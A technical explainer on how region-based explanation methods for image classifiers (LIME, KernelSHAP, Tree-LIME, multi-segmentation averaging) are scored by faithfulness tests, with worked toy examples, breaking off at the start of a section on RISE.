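# Testing image-classifier explanations that score regions instead of pixels

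## What do tests of image explanations assume?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one number for each class it can recognise, such as "dog", "goldfish" or "electric guitar". This number, called the class score, is either a probability or the raw value from which the network computes the probability, depending on the system. The score doesn't show which parts of the picture it depends on, so researchers have built many methods that try to identify these parts for one picture and one class at a time.

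Most of these methods produce attributions, which are numbers representing how much each part of the input contributed to one output of the classifier. If the parts are single pixels, the attributions make up a saliency map, which people usually view as a heatmap over the picture. Other methods start from a segmentation, which divides the picture into regions, and treat each region as one unit. These regions are also called superpixels. In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) define a superpixel as a connected component of a partition of the image's pixels. Every pixel therefore belongs to exactly one region, and each region is a single connected piece.

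The best-known tests of explanation quality were developed around saliency maps. Region explanations fit these tests only partly, and adapting the explanations to fit can change the result.

### One photograph, two explanations

A classifier might give "dog" a score of 0.90 for a photograph of a dog on a lawn. If the photograph is 224 pixels high and 224 wide, it has 50,176 pixels.

One way to explain the score uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on the class score. They began with a case where this is easy, a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

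S(I) = w·I + b

Here I is the list of pixel values, w the list of weights and b a constant. A pixel's importance is the magnitude of its weight. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given picture. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel values, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the method keeps the largest magnitude. For the dog photograph this gives 50,176 numbers. The heatmap might show bright specks on the eyes and muzzle, a fainter line along the back and some stray dots in the grass. Boubekki and colleagues note that methods that work pixel by pixel may treat neighbouring pixels independently, which produces fragmented heatmaps.

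*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores on copies of the picture with some regions greyed out. Suppose we use LIME to explain the same score for the dog photograph. The segmentation divides the photograph into 50 regions, and LIME, limited to four, picks out the head (0.30), the chest (0.12), a foreleg (0.08) and a patch of grass under the paws (0.05). The explanation shows these four regions in colour and the rest in grey. The paper's own example uses a limit of ten and explains the top three classes that Google's Inception network gave for one photograph: electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from the regions for "electric guitar" that the network had classified an acoustic guitar as electric because of the fretboard.

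The heatmap scores the dog's left eye and the tip of its ear separately, but the region explanation gives the whole head a single score, so it doesn't show whether the eye mattered more than the ear.

### Faithfulness and how to test it

Both explanations may look sensible and still be wrong about the classifier. They would then lack faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. This differs from agreement with human judgement. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road to arrive at "car", an explanation that highlights the road is faithful, but it does badly when the tester compares it with a box drawn around the car.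 Similarly, the patch of grass in the dog example doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful, because the classifier may be relying on the grass when it shouldn't.

A tester can find out what a classifier relies on by masking, which means hiding part of the picture and seeing how the score changes. The content that replaces the hidden part is called the fill, and no fill is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues list zeros, a constant grey and blur among the options, and warn that each can introduce false evidence. For example, an oval patch of the picture on a plain canvas may lead the classifier to predict "balloon".

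Two families of test dominate the literature.

- **Removal and restoration tests** take parts of the picture away, or put them back, in the order of importance that the explanation gives. The best-known are deletion, where a faithful explanation should make the class score fall fast, and insertion, where it should make the score rise fast.
- **Randomisation tests** replace the classifier's learned weights with random ones and compute the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on what the classifier had learned.

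Removal and restoration tests change the image but not the classifier, while randomisation tests change the classifier but not the image. Shanklin and colleagues' framework covers only tests of a fixed model, and they point out that tests that change the model need further structure. A good result on one kind of test is therefore not a substitute for a result on the other.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

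These tests usually assume that every pixel has a score, that the scores rank the pixels, and that a tester can compare two explanations pixel by pixel.

The statement of the problem often assumes a score for every pixel. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes explanation as giving each pixel a relevance score between 0 and 1 for its contribution to a class. The assumption of an order goes back at least to Simonyan and colleagues' stated aim, and deletion and insertion tests need an order to determine what to remove or add first. Randomisation tests assume pixel-by-pixel comparison because they need to measure how alike two explanations are. Studies of whether two methods agree make the same assumption.

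Tests of image explanations assume that each pixel has a score, that the scores order the pixels, and that two explanations can be matched pixel by pixel. A region explanation can meet the same three assumptions with regions as the unit, as long as the explanations being matched use the same segmentation. Whether it meets them with pixels as the unit depends on what the method returns.

| Assumption | Gradient heatmap | A score for every region | A few regions without scores |
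|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel has a score | Met | Met after conversion: each pixel takes the score of its region | Not met; a pixel is only in or out |
| The scores order the pixels | Met, apart from chance ties | Met between regions with different scores, never inside a region | Not met; the highlighted part comes before the rest and that is all |
| Two explanations can be compared pixel by pixel | Met | Met after conversion, but differences in segmentation count as differences in explanation | Only as the overlap of two shapes |

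The conversion in the middle column produces a piecewise-constant map. Like a saliency map, it has one value per pixel, but it contains no more information than the region scores. If the four regions of the dog photograph keep their scores and the other 46 get zero, the map has 50,176 entries but only five different values. If the head covers 3,000 pixels, all of them have the value 0.30. Pixels with equal scores are tied, and the explanation doesn't determine which to remove first.

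Researchers still run pixel tests on such maps. When Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion, they masked a photograph of a goldfish pixel by pixel according to LIME's map and others, and blamed LIME's reliance on superpixels for its inferior maps. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, scored LIME and its close relative KernelSHAP with deletion and insertion in steps of 502 pixels, one per cent of a picture of this size. At that rate the dog's head takes about six steps to remove, in an order that LIME did not supply. Danese and colleagues recognised the difficulty in their own method, which divides the picture into 256 patches. Their regression can give many patches the same value, often zero, so they added a second, weaker estimate to rank the tied patches.

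Other researchers run the test on regions instead of pixels. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses a deletion test that ranks LIME's regions and masks them one after another. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, converts saliency maps into patch scores before removing anything. This is the reverse of a piecewise-constant map, which gives each pixel the score of its region.

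Converting pixel attributions to region scores can also change test results. Boubekki and colleagues averaged pixel attributions over regions and ran a test that removes the least important parts first, where a higher score is better. On 1,000 images, the average score of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score backwards through the network, rose from 25.1 to 69.3 per cent with regions from a standard segmentation program. The score of integrated gradients, another pixel method, fell from 47.7 to 42.1 per cent. The classifier and the underlying pixel attributions stayed the same, so the change from pixels to regions was enough to change the scores.

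Comparisons between methods also depend on the unit. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how far explanation methods agree on the same picture. They compared LIME with KernelSHAP by region, on photographs that came already segmented, and found a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They compared gradient methods by pixel, and found a correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. These results don't establish that region methods are more dependable, because LIME and KernelSHAP both fit additive models to the classifier's scores on masked pictures, they used the same regions, and a few regions are far easier to put in the same order than tens of thousands of pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may vary with how finely the image is represented.

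### Set, order and size

An explanation may supply a set of parts, an order of parts, or a size for each part's effect, and distinguishing these clears up much of the confusion. In the dog example, the set is the head, chest, foreleg and grass, and the order ranks them in that sequence. The sizes are the four numbers, and a reader can take the 0.30 as a prediction that greying out the head will lower the class score by about 0.30.

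The sizes of the scores give an order, apart from ties, and a cutoff turns that order into a set. The order can't be recovered from the set, nor the sizes from the order. A method may also compute more than it shows. LIME outputs a weight for each region it selects, but the pictures that Ribeiro and colleagues print show only which regions have positive weight, which is a set. Some methods instead return a rule, such as that the answer stays "dog" as long as the head and chest are visible. Such a rule names a set of regions and adds a condition about it, but doesn't rank the regions.

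Shanklin and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, separating attributions from selections of parts that have no values attached. They also note that the same list of attributions can be used to predict score changes, rank features, or select the top few. Requiring explanations to be faithful does not specify which of these uses a test should check.

The choice matters, because an explanation can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Suppose that hiding all four regions of the dog photograph lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20. The classifier did depend on this set. Now suppose that with only these four regions visible the score is 0.40. Then the set was not sufficient to support the original answer, so even a bare set has two meanings that need separate tests. The sizes face a stricter demand. For a linear surrogate, the predicted drop from hiding several regions is the sum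 of their scores:

0.30 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.55

The actual drop was 0.70, so the sizes are off by 0.15 even if the order of the four is perfect. Shanklin and colleagues show that this kind of conflict also affects how explanations are ranked. They use three measures: whether the answer depends on a set, whether the set suffices for the answer, and whether attributions predict score changes. For every pair of these measures, there are cases in which the two rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

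The size of an importance value also means different things in different methods. A gradient describes how a tiny change to a pixel would affect the score, not how hiding the pixel altogether would. Practitioners seem to be aware of such differences. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 24 held that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. Of the 25, 21 compared the set of top features, 19 the direction of each feature's effect, and 18 the order among the top features. The group is small, and all of them used such tools at work, but their habits make sense because these comparisons don't require the methods to share a scale.

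Deletion and insertion results depend only on the order of the region scores, not their sizes. Multiplying every region score in the dog example by ten would leave both results unchanged. But the explanation would then predict that hiding the four regions lowers the classifier's score by 5.5, on a scale that ends at 1.

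## How do surrogate methods score regions?

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a linear model, called a surrogate model, to the classifier's scores and use its coefficients as the region scores. Both methods need only the class scores that the classifier returns for each picture, so they work on classifiers of any internal design. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each masked copy of the picture in the fit, which changes the region scores for some classifiers.

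### LIME step by step

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, set out the procedure as LIME's software carries it out by default.

1. A segmentation program divides the picture into d regions. The default program, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position.
2. The software draws a list of d zeros and ones, tossing a fair coin for each region. A one leaves the region visible and a zero hides it. Repeating this gives n lists.
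3. Each list produces a masked copy of the picture. Hidden regions take their own average colour.
4. The classifier scores every copy. The class score of copy i is yᵢ.
5. Each copy gets a weight πᵢ, which is larger for copies closer to the original.
6. A weighted regression fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the zeros and ones. The coefficient of each region is its score.

LIME needs many masked copies because a single one gives little information about individual regions. In XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a classifier gives a picture of a parrot a score of 0.833, which falls to 0.648 when the fill covers the regions on the parrot's head. The drop of 0.185 is the combined effect of covering those regions. To divide it among them, LIME needs other copies in which only some of the head regions are covered.

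The regression chooses the coefficients β that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 if region j is visible in copy i and 0 otherwise. The part in brackets is the linear model's error on copy i, and β₀ is the linear model's prediction for a picture with every region hidden. The last term is a penalty that pulls the region scores towards zero, which makes this a ridge regression.

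The formula for the weights is the kernel:

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²), with Dᵢ = 1 − √(vᵢ/d)

In this formula, vᵢ is the number of visible regions in copy i, and ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The weight depends on how many regions the copy hides, not on which ones. A copy that hides a tenth of the regions has a weight of 0.98, one that hides half has 0.50, and one that hides nine tenths has 0.02.

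The L in LIME stands for "local", but the default settings produce hardly any copies close to the original picture. With 50 regions, about 97 per cent of the copies have between 18 and 32 regions hidden, and their weights range from 0.73 down to 0.28. Only about one copy in 80,000 has ten or fewer regions hidden. The regression is therefore fitted to pictures that are roughly half covered, apart from the original, which the software includes in the data.

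The kernel makes a general formula for the scores hard to read, but Garreau and Mardaoui show that it simplifies when the kernel is very wide, so that all copies count equally. With many copies, the score of region j then approaches a difference between two averages:

βⱼ = (average class score when j is visible) − (average class score when j is hidden)

The other regions are covered or left visible at random in both averages. A region's score therefore describes its effect across many partly covered pictures, which can differ from the effect of hiding only that region in the original picture.

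The random draws also make the scores vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the scores converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their bound on how many copies this takes grows with the seventh power of d and contains a factor of e^(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width, so it is far too loose to give any assurance about a run with 1,000 copies.

### Defaults in the paper and in the software

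The LIME software differs from the method in the original paper at almost every step. The table compares what Ribeiro and colleagues described in 2016 with the default values in LIME's documentation and source code.

| Setting | Original paper | Authors' software |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift |
| Number of copies | Left to the user | 1,000 |
| Regions visible in a copy | A random number, drawn uniformly | Each region with probability 1/2 |
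| Fill | Grey | The region's average colour |
| Distance in the kernel | Between the pixel values of the two pictures | Between the lists of zeros and ones |
| Kernel width | Left to the user | 0.25 |
| Regions in the fitted model | At most K, with K = 10 in the guitar example | All |
| Regions in the displayed picture | Those with positive scores | The five highest positive scores |

The published method and the software limit the number of regions at different steps. Ribeiro and colleagues first select K regions with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the linear model on those K alone. The software fits all the regions together and discards most of them only when it draws the picture. So five highlighted regions can come from a model with ten coefficients or one with sixty. Quickshift produced about sixty regions on average for Garreau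 and Mardaoui's photographs.

The software fills each hidden region with that region's own mean colour, although a comment in the source code incorrectly describes the fill as the mean colour of the whole image.

Other toolkits have different defaults. R-universe's *Package 'lime'* documents a version for the programming language R with a target of 50 regions, 1,000 copies and a grey fill. LIME in the toolkit from the research project DEEL uses 150 copies, Euclidean distance, a kernel width of 45 and a ridge penalty of 2. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* wraps the original LIME software but sets the width to 25. The distance in the formula above is never more than 1, so a width of 25 gives every copy a weight above 0.999, and closeness to the original image hardly matters. A result for "LIME with default settings" can't be reproduced without the name of the toolkit, and the choice of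 segmentation can also change the scores.

### Ten pixels in three regions

A very small picture makes it possible to write out the whole calculation. Suppose that a picture has ten pixels and that the classifier adds up the weights of the visible ones. A pixel under the fill contributes zero. The segmentation produces three regions:

- Region A has two pixels, with weights 0.25 and 0.05.
- Region B has five pixels, one with weight 0.50 and four with weight 0.
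- Region C has three pixels, with weights 0.10, 0.10 and 0.

Three regions can be visible or hidden in eight combinations, so there are only eight different masked images.

| A | B | C | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.00 |
| visible | hidden | hidden | 0.30 |
| hidden | visible | hidden | 0.50 |
| hidden | hidden | visible | 0.20 |
| visible | visible | hidden | 0.80 |
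| visible | hidden | visible | 0.50 |
| hidden | visible | visible | 0.70 |
| visible | visible | visible | 1.00 |

The difference between averages gives the region scores directly. The four images with A visible have an average class score of 0.65, and the four with A hidden have an average of 0.35, so A's score is 0.30. For B the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 0.50. For C they are 0.60 and 0.40, which gives 0.20. The fitted model is

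class score = 0.30 z_A + 0.50 z_B + 0.20 z_C

with an intercept of zero, and it reproduces all eight rows exactly. Since every error is zero, the weights multiply zeros and no kernel could lead to a different answer. Only the ridge penalty disturbs the result slightly. With 1,000 equally weighted copies and the software's penalty of 1, A's score shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.299. With 150 copies and a penalty of 2 it would be about 0.285. B and C shrink by the same proportion, so the order stays the same.

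Garreau and Mardaoui prove the general result behind this example. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To get a region's score, multiply each pixel's weight by the difference between its value and the fill, then add up these products over the region. As in the example, the score doesn't depend on the kernel width. Even a pixel with a large weight contributes nothing if its value equals the fill. In the ten-pixel picture, a pixel's "weight" means the whole product of its fixed weight and this difference.

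The result holds only approximately for real networks, because they aren't linear. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the network with a linear approximation, whose pixel weights are the average gradients along a straight path from the original picture to the fully masked one. The region score then becomes the sum of the region's integrated gradients, the pixel attributions that this path produces. They compared LIME's top five regions with the top five from these sums, dividing the number of regions in both lists by the number in at least one, so that identical lists score 1. On small pictures the agreement was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for the deepest one. On 1,000 ordinary photographs it was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks, which means that the lists shared roughly three regions out of five. A random choice would reach about 0.05. The exact scores differed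 considerably, so for a large network a region score is only loosely a sum of pixel contributions.

### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's kernel because it seemed reasonable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived a different kernel from Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide the result of joint work among the participants. Here the participants are the regions. If we start from a fully masked picture and uncover the regions one at a time, the class score can change at each step. The Shapley value of region j is the change when j is uncovered, averaged over all possible orders.

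An exact calculation needs the class score of every possible masked copy, and 50 regions allow about 10¹⁵ of them. Lundberg and Lee show that a weighted linear regression over all the copies has the Shapley values as its coefficients, so a regression on a sample of copies can estimate them. The regression has no ridge penalty, and the weight of a copy with v visible regions out of d is the Shapley kernel:

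π(v) = (d − 1) / [C(d, v) · v · (d − v)]

C(d, v) is the number of ways to choose v regions out of d. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) also describes KernelSHAP as a linear model that minimises the squared error on masked inputs, weighted by this kernel. Software can therefore reuse LIME's implementation. DEEL's *Kernel Shap* describes the method as LIME with a particular kernel, masking function and surrogate model. By default, it uses quickshift regions and 800 masked copies of the image.

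The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a copy that hides one region gets the same weight as a copy that shows only one. Copies that hide about half the regions get very little weight. With 50 regions, a copy that hides one has a weight of 0.02, and a copy that hides 25 has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Vastly more copies hide 25 regions than hide one, but their combined weight is still less than a tenth of that of the 50 copies that hide one. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for Shapley values, describes drawing copies in proportion to their weights. With 50 regions, about 23 per cent of these draws would show exactly one region or hide exactly one, which LIME's coin tosses practically never do.

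For the fully visible and the fully masked picture the formula divides by zero, and the weight is infinite. The model must therefore match the classifier exactly on these two pictures:

β₀ = class score of the fully masked picture

β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ = class score of the original picture

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes these conditions into the regression as constraints, while *shapr* notes that a large constant such as 10⁶ can replace the infinite weights. The second condition is the additivity constraint. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it completeness. LIME's surrogate model also sums region scores, but its total need not equal the classifier's score for the original picture.

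In the ten-pixel example, both methods give 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 because the surrogate fits every row, including the two ends. The methods can differ when regions act together. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if A, B and C are all visible and 0 in the other seven cases. LIME with equal weights gives each region 0.25, with an intercept of −0.25, so it predicts 0.50 for the original picture, although the true score is 1. KernelSHAP gives each region 1/3, with an intercept of 0, so it correctly predicts 1.

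Garreau and Mardaoui study this kind of classifier as a detector of a shape that spans several regions, and find that LIME divides the importance evenly among those regions. They state that each region's share is about 1/2ᵖ for p regions, which would be 1/8 here. However, their general formula gives 1/4, and so does fitting the eight rows directly.

The additivity constraint causes errors when only some of the regions are visible. With two of the three regions visible, KernelSHAP predicts 2/3 and LIME predicts 0.25, while the classifier returns 0. No linear model can fit all eight rows, and the kernel determines how the errors are spread across them. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise notes that LIME's exponential kernel and the Shapley kernel divide non-linear effects differently among the features.

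Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley kernel with a uniqueness proof. Only Shapley values satisfy the additivity constraint and two further conditions: an absent feature gets no score, and a feature's score never falls when the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They argue that methods that break these conditions produce unintuitive results. This is a good reason to prefer KernelSHAP for dividing a total among regions, but a weaker reason to expect accurate predictions for partly masked pictures, since none of the conditions requires them. The conditions also don't determine which fill to use. Grey and blur give different Shapley values for the same picture, and both sets meet every condition.

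### What the methods return

The most complete output is the list of all d region scores with their signs. A negative score means that the class score tends to be higher when the region is hidden. LIME's software sorts the list by absolute value and also returns the intercept, the surrogate's prediction for the original picture and R², a measure of how well the linear model fits the copies. If a fence in the dog photograph scored −0.20, it would be listed between the head (0.30) and the chest (0.12), even though it counts against "dog". A deletion test that removes the most supportive regions first therefore has to sort the list again by signed score.

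Most readers see a mask, which marks the top k regions and leaves out the rest. In the ten-pixel example with k = 2, the mask has ones for the seven pixels of A and B and zeros for the three pixels of C. It doesn't show that B scored higher than A. Colour doesn't restore this information in the original display, because the opacity of a coloured region there doesn't depend on its score, according to VisuaLIME, an alternative implementation.

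With equal weights, limiting the surrogate model itself to regions A and B leaves their scores at 0.30 and 0.50 but raises the intercept to 0.10, the average contribution of the omitted region C. The model then predicts 0.90 for the full picture instead of 1.00.

A piecewise-constant map gives each pixel the score of its region. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used such maps as their LIME heatmaps in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. For the ten-pixel picture, the map contains 0.30 twice, 0.50 five times and 0.20 three times. The four pixels of B that contribute nothing have the same value as the one that contributes 0.50, which is the highest in the map. The three region scores satisfy the additivity constraint because they add up to the class score of 1.00, but the pixel values add up to 3.70, so they can't be read as the contributions of single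 pixels.

*Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2019) introduces Tree-LIME, which keeps LIME's regions, masked copies and weights but replaces its linear surrogate with a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about which regions are visible. Tree-LIME looks for the shallowest tree whose error is acceptable. Each path through the tree ends in a prediction, the average class score of the copies that follow it. For a photograph that the Inception network classified as an African chameleon with a probability of 0.9935, one path led through regions 28, 22 and 30, all visible, to a prediction of 0.991.

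A tree can represent an interaction that a linear model has to spread over separate scores. For the classifier that requires A, B and C together, a tree with three questions reproduces the output exactly, predicting 1 if all three regions are visible and 0 otherwise. For the ten-pixel classifier, which has no interactions, a tree needs eight paths to reproduce the table, while the linear model needs only three numbers. A path also resembles the rules that methods such as Anchors return.

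Shi and colleagues report that the tree is more faithful than the linear model. Inception gave one photograph a 0.4785 probability of being a table lamp, while the linear model predicted 0.6264 and the tree 0.4309. The tree was also closer for the next two classes. This evidence is weak because the comparison measures error only on the original picture, and Tree-LIME uses that same error to choose the tree's depth. KernelSHAP would have zero error on this measure because of its additivity constraint, however badly it predicted the masked copies.

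Tree-LIME also measures each region's importance by how much the questions about it reduce the variance of the class score. For the chameleon, the values were 0.7164, 0.0709 and 0.0259. These values depend on the order of the questions. In the three-region classifier, A, B and C play identical roles, so the choice of first question is arbitrary. If the questions come in the order A, B, C, the standard calculation gives the regions 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of the variance. A tester who ranked the regions by these shares would be testing an order that the classifier's behaviour doesn't support.

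The input to both trees and linear models is only a list of which regions are visible and which are hidden, but some classifiers respond to properties that such a list leaves out. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Every region has the sepia tone, so the presence or absence of particular regions can't explain the label.

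## Why is there no order of pixels inside a region, and can one be made?

LIME and KernelSHAP show or hide each region as a whole, so the class scores they collect contain no information about which of its pixels matter most. Extra masked copies don't help, because they too show or hide whole regions. To order the pixels, a method must either mask pixels in the same region differently or make an assumption about how importance varies inside it.

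### The argument in three premises

1. The method collects class scores only for images in which each region is either wholly visible or wholly masked.
2. Two classifiers that give the same class scores on all these images get the same explanation.
3. Two such classifiers can still depend on different pixels inside every region.

If all three hold, the explanation can't determine an order of pixels inside a region, because the same explanation would have to fit classifiers with different orders.

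The first premise describes how the software builds its copies. Garreau and Mardaoui write the value of pixel u in copy i as

xᵢᵤ = zᵢⱼ ξᵤ + (1 − zᵢⱼ) ξ̄ᵤ

Here ξᵤ is the pixel's original value, ξ̄ᵤ is its fill, and zᵢⱼ is the one or zero for region j, which contains the pixel. All pixels in a region share the same zᵢⱼ.

For the second premise, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) provides a useful way to separate the parts of an explanation method. It describes 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, by three choices: how the method removes parts of the input, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each part's influence. In LIME and KernelSHAP, the classifier affects the result only through its class scores on the masked images. If two classifiers give the same scores on these images, the regression receives the same data and returns the same coefficients,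 as long as the segmentation, fill and random draws are also the same.

Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for the values that LIME's scores approach with many copies confirms this:

βⱼ = (1/c) · [σ₁ E(πf) + σ₂ E(πzⱼf) + σ₃ Σₖ≠ⱼ E(πzₖf)]

In this formula, f is the class score of a random masked copy, π is the copy's weight, and E is the average over all the copies that LIME could draw. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of regions and the kernel width. The result requires that the class score is bounded and that the regression has no ridge penalty. Garreau and Mardaoui consider it reasonable to ignore the penalty because LIME's 1,000 copies far outnumber the regions.

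The formula is also linear in f, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Suppose two classifiers give the same score on every masked copy. The difference between their scores is then zero on all the copies, so LIME gives that difference a score of zero in every region, however much the classifiers disagree about single pixels.

### Two classifiers with the same explanation

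The ten-pixel classifier from the previous section shows that the third premise is true. We can call it the concentrated classifier because all of region B's 0.50 comes from one pixel. An even classifier instead spreads each region's total equally over the region's pixels.

| Region | Region score | Pixel contributions, concentrated classifier | Pixel contributions, even classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
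| A (2 pixels) | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.15 each |
| B (5 pixels) | 0.50 | 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 each |
| C (3 pixels) | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10, 0 | 0.067 each |

Both classifiers give the same class score on each of the eight masked images, so LIME and KernelSHAP return the same region scores for both. Yet the most important pixel is in B for the concentrated classifier and in A for the even one. An image that hides only B's first pixel would distinguish the two, with a class score of 0.50 for the concentrated classifier and 0.90 for the even one, but neither LIME nor KernelSHAP produces such an image.

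The region score doesn't determine the sign of a pixel's contribution either. If one pixel of B contributed 0.90, another −0.40 and the rest nothing, B's score would still be 0.50. A region whose pixels contribute 0.50 and −0.50 gets a score of zero, although both pixels matter. For a classifier that adds up pixel contributions, the three region scores give only three sums for ten unknown contributions. In the dog photograph, 50 region scores give 50 sums for 50,176 unknown contributions.

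Pihlgren and Främling (2024) likewise state in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that most methods that mask parts of an image can't distinguish between pixels within a segment.

### What a region score adds up

With λᵤ as the coefficient for pixel u, Garreau and Mardaoui's result for linear classifiers is

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ), summed over the pixels u of region j

With a black fill, ξ̄ᵤ is zero, and a region's score is the sum of each pixel's value times its coefficient. LIME's default fill is the region's average colour, so the sum instead uses each pixel's difference from that average. If a classifier measures overall brightness, every pixel has the same coefficient, so these differences cancel out within each region and every region score is zero. The explanation is then blank even though the class score depends on every pixel.

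For smooth networks, LIME's link to integrated gradients does not provide the missing order, because Garreau and Mardaoui compared only sums over regions, and a region's sum does not determine the values of its pixels. The link also requires a classifier with useful gradients. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero everywhere, so its integrated gradients are zero whatever LIME returns.

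### Why a heatmap of region scores looks like an order

A program can sort the values of a piecewise-constant map like any other list of numbers. For the ten-pixel picture, sorting puts the five pixels of B first, then the two of A, then the three of C. Inside each block, the program must order the pixels by something unrelated to the explanation, such as their positions in the file. The map is compatible with 5! × 2! × 3! = 1,440 different orders of the ten pixels.

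Even the order between the blocks is doubtful when we apply it to pixels. B has a higher total than A, so the map ranks every pixel of B above every pixel of A. For the concentrated classifier, this ranking is wrong for four of B's five pixels, which contribute nothing. For the even classifier, it is wrong for all five, because A has the lower total only through having fewer pixels.

Returning only the top k regions removes more information. With k = 2, the explanation marks the seven pixels of A and B, and the number of compatible orders rises to 7! × 3! = 30,240. If LIME highlights five of 50 regions, a reader can't tell which of the other 45 count strongly against the class, which have no effect, and which just missed the top five. Garreau and Mardaoui mention that users can also highlight the regions with the most negative scores in another colour, which recovers the sign for those regions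 but not their order.

### What it takes to rank two pixels

The most direct way to order the pixels in a region is to hide them one at a time. For the dog photograph, this would take 50,176 more queries to the classifier, and the results might be of little use. Pihlgren and Främling note that the information in an image generally lies in relationships between many pixels, so hiding one is unlikely to have much effect. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking many pixels independently has the opposite problem, because slight changes in pixel values can then cause large changes in the class score.

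Practical methods therefore hide groups of pixels and vary the groups. A query helps rank two pixels only if it treats them differently, for example by hiding one and showing the other. Without such queries, any order between the two comes from interpolation or another rule the method applies afterwards.

### Averaging over several segmentations

A second segmentation with different borders can separate pixels that share a region in the first. The method scores the regions of each segmentation and gives every pixel the average score of the regions that contain it. The new order comes from new queries to the classifier, because each segmentation needs its own masked images.

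Suppose a second segmentation of the ten-pixel picture has only two regions. One contains both pixels of A and the first pixel of B, and the other contains the remaining seven pixels. The concentrated classifier gives these regions scores of 0.80 and 0.20, and the even classifier gives them 0.40 and 0.60.

| Pixels | Average score, concentrated classifier | Average score, even classifier |
|---|---|---|
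| A, both pixels | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| B, first pixel | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| B, other four pixels | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| C, all three pixels | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The explanations of the two classifiers now differ, which was impossible with one segmentation. For the concentrated classifier, the average correctly puts B's first pixel at the top. For the even classifier, it puts B's other four pixels at the top, although A's pixels contribute more. The seven-pixel region has a high total mainly because it is large.

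We could correct for size by using region density, a region's score divided by its number of pixels. The averages then put A's pixels first for both classifiers, which is right for the even classifier but wrong for the concentrated one. With two segmentations, the result responds to differences inside a region, but the order can still be wrong. Pixels that share a region in every segmentation, such as B's other four, stay tied.

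MFPP (Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid) uses this idea with segmentations at several scales. According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), it creates random masks at each scale, runs the classifier on the masked images and combines the results. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) adds that the method needs new masks for every image because the segments depend on the image. The MULTEX algorithm in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) starts with large random regions and refines them step by step. It repeats this from other starting regions and combines the results into one map, which becomes smoother with each repetition.

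Boubekki and colleagues describe another averaging method that needs no masked images. It computes pixel attributions by passing information backwards through the network, averages them within each region of several segmentations, and returns a weighted average of the results. The order of the pixels comes from the original attributions, which the segmentations only smooth.

### RISE: random masks with random shifts

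RISE, the explanation method that Petsiuk and colleagues named their paper after, scores a pixel by the average class score over random masks that leave the pixel visible:

S(p) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(p) = 1 ]

I is the picture, M is a random mask, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. The software estimates this average from N masks:

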